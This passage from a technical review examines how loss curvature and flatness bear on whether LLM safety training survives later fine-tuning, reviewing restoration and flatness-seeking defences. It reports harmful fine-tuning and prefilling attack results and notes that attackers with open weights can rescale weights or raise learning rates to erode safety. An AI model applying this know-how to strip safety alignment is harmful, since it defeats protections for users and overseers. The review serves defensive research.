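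The score uses only the finished weights, so it can test whether large movement along sensitive directions is correlated with harm, but not whether curvature caused that movement or how the harm grew over time. A direct test of the fourth-power law would measure the alignment loss at many early steps and plot it against time on logarithmic axes, where the law predicts a slope of 4.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, does follow training step by step. Its experiments fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on different mixtures of new data and pretraining data, and then trained it on pretraining data alone. At each step δ of this second phase, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into two parts:

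change in loss ≈ g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, whose improvement later training could undo. If the step is orthogonal to g, the gradient term is zero, but the loss can still rise because of curvature. For example, with a curvature of 10 along the step and a step length of 0.1, it rises by 0.05. As the share of new data in the original mixture increased, the curvature term became more important and the curvature along the direction of the later updates increased.

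This result supports part of Springer and colleagues' account, that curvature can erase learned behaviour even when the two tasks' gradients do not conflict. It does not test their claim that the new task's curvature bends the fine-tuning path. The result also suggests why mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning makes the new behaviour last longer. However, a model with 70 million weights provides only weak evidence about safety training in large models.

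### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning hides safe behaviour without erasing it. They plotted the loss on harmful text over a small grid of weights around a model, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the curvature at each grid point:

structural difference = (1 − |correlation between the curvatures|) × 100%

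For LLaMA-3 8B with LoRA, the difference was 12.79% for harmful text and 71.98% for general instructions, corresponding to absolute correlations of 0.87 and 0.28. The pattern of losses across individual harmful examples also stayed almost the same, with correlations of 0.99 in several models and about 0.8 in two others.

A correlation cannot show that a model is still safe. It stays the same if the loss falls by the same amount on every harmful example. The formula also ignores the sign, so a bowl that turned into a hill of the same shape would count as unchanged. In the 2026 journal version by Bach and colleagues, LoRA training on ordinary instructions raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5%, although the correlation for harmful text was 0.995, which indicates almost no change.

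Their repair method is more convincing than the measure. It raises the loss on harmful text while allowing the loss on the fine-tuning task to rise by at most 0.1. The direction of the update is approximately

H⁻¹∇L(harmful)

where H is the Hessian of the task loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the update small where the task loss curves sharply and large where it is flat. Suppose the task loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the harmful loss has a slope of 1 in both. To first order, an ordinary gradient step that raises the harmful loss by 1 raises the task loss by about 1.26. The curvature-aware step achieves the same at a cost of about 0.05.

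Bach and colleagues approximate H⁻¹ from changes in the gradient and use it to make three updates to the LoRA weights. This reduced Llama's harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0%. Its task loss rose from 1.2 to 1.3, compared with 1.9 before fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 24.7% to 1.5%, and the task loss rose from 1.2 to 1.4. A simpler method pushed the loss on harmful answers much higher but left 22.0% of Llama's answers harmful, perhaps because making a harmful answer improbable does not necessarily make the model refuse.

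These results show that much safer weights can lie close to a fine-tuned model, at nearly the same task loss. But the repaired models did not regain all of their original robustness. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the attack succeeded 47.4% of the time on the original Llama, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair. The repair also made Qwen much more resistant to random noise in its weights, but as the basin measurements showed, a model can tolerate far larger weight changes from random noise than from fine-tuning.

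### Safety training that seeks flat regions

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) adds SAM to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the safer of two answers. It also tests a version that takes SAM's uphill step only in the 1% of neurons most closely related to safety. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3-8B's answers that one of the paper's two automatic judges rated unsafe.

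| Training | Same kind of prompts as in training | Four other safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.6 | 28.8 |
| DPO with SAM on all weights | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| DPO with SAM on selected neurons | 27.3 | 26.3 |

Flatness made little difference here. Changing the objective to Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed for unreliable preference labels, reduced the first figure to 4.4%. The best token-level version of the paper's method reached 2.8%.

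They also report that the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from 25.2 in the original model to 15.0 with DPO, 9.5 with Dr.DPO and 6.2 with their method, while safety improved at each stage. Most of this fall came with DPO and Dr.DPO, which do not seek flatness. Fitting the preferences better may alone have caused it. DPO's loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer, and its curvature in m is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.045 at a margin of 3. The eigenvalues therefore do not show that flatness made the models safer. The experiments also tested new prompts and incorrect training labels, which are different threats from further fine-tuning.

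Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, did test further fine-tuning, with a different kind of flatness. During safety training, they keep the loss on harmful answers high and also minimise

L(harmful) at the current weights − lowest L(harmful) within distance ρ

Someone who later trains the model on harmful answers starts on a plateau, where it is hard to reduce the loss on those answers with a small step.

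*Antibody* then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them GSM8K maths problems and 20% harmful. The complete method also gives less weight to training examples whose answers the model assigns a low probability compared with a refusal, and it trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update. Booster, an earlier defence, uses the same flatness update with a fixed strength, whereas *Antibody* adjusts the strength at each step.

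| Defence | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flatness | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Flatness and weighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| All three parts | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% |

Flatness alone almost halved the rate of harmful answers, and Booster's simpler version reduced it further. The other two parts of the complete method accounted for most of the remaining improvement. When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, the rate was only 2.1% without a defence and 1.0% with the complete method, so this experiment provides little evidence about the drift that harmless data can cause.

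The protection also weakened with stronger training. Booster's rate of harmful answers rose considerably between 10 and 100 passes over the data. The full *Antibody* method stayed below 10% in that test, but its harmful answers began to rise sharply at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual setting. A plateau would be expected to have this effect, because it slows training without stopping it.

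The closest tests of whether ordinary SAM's effects survive later training come from unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) found that SAM made the removed knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to false descriptions by models that take images as input. Removing knowledge is a different task from teaching refusal, but both need a change that survives further training.

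### The objection from rescaling

Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a network's sharpness can change without any change in its output. In (ab − 1)², the output depends only on the product ab, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are the same model, yet the second has 50 times the curvature. The same applies to LoRA, because multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves BA unchanged. Since flatness can vary this much between identical models, it cannot by itself explain why one model behaves better than another. A lower Hessian eigenvalue, such as the one Yang and colleagues report, could in principle come from rescaling alone.

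One reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of each weight. Adaptive SAM, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows larger changes to larger weights. A 1% increase in both a and b raises the product from 1 to 1.0201 at either point, so the two versions count as equally sharp.

A second reply, for alignment that has to survive later training, is that gradient descent itself depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose a later task requires ab = 2, and training takes one step on (ab − 2)² with a learning rate of 0.01. From (a, b) = (1, 1), the product rises to 1.04. From (10, 0.1), it jumps to 3.0. The two models give identical answers before training, but the sharper one changes far more. Ordinary sharpness reflects this difference, unlike the scale-free version.

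The objection is therefore weaker against claims about durability than against claims about behaviour on new inputs. It still matters for security, because anyone who has the weights of an open model can rescale them or raise the learning rate. Flatness that only slows training at one scale gives limited protection against a determined attacker.

### A different minimum or a sturdier point

Some researchers describe these methods as ways of escaping poor basins. In *A Better Start*, Chen, Wen and colleagues adjust early step sizes according to how erratically the loss responds to the learning rate. They claim that this steers models past nearby suboptimal basins. In their most striking result, accuracy on a task with two possible answers rose from 49.46% to 91.78%. Accuracy near 50% suggests that the original run had failed, like the BERT runs that Mosbach and colleagues rescued with smaller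 early steps. Recovering from such a failure does not show that the model escaped a minimum.

The evidence on flatness and safety better fits a move to a more robust point in the same basin than a move to a different minimum. Fine-tuning runs that share pretrained weights often have no barrier between them, and SAM can reach flatter weights by moving along a valley. Bach and colleagues also greatly improved safety with a few repair updates that barely raised the task loss. However, they did not measure the loss along the path, and Yang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues compared curvature and behaviour, which cannot show which basin a model is in.

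Interpolating between a SAM solution and an ordinary one would help, provided the test included curved paths. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² rises to 4.1 on the straight line between (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but stays at zero along the curve ab = 1, which also joins them. A fair test would also fine-tune both models on the same new data until they reached the same task loss, then compare how often they still refused harmful requests.
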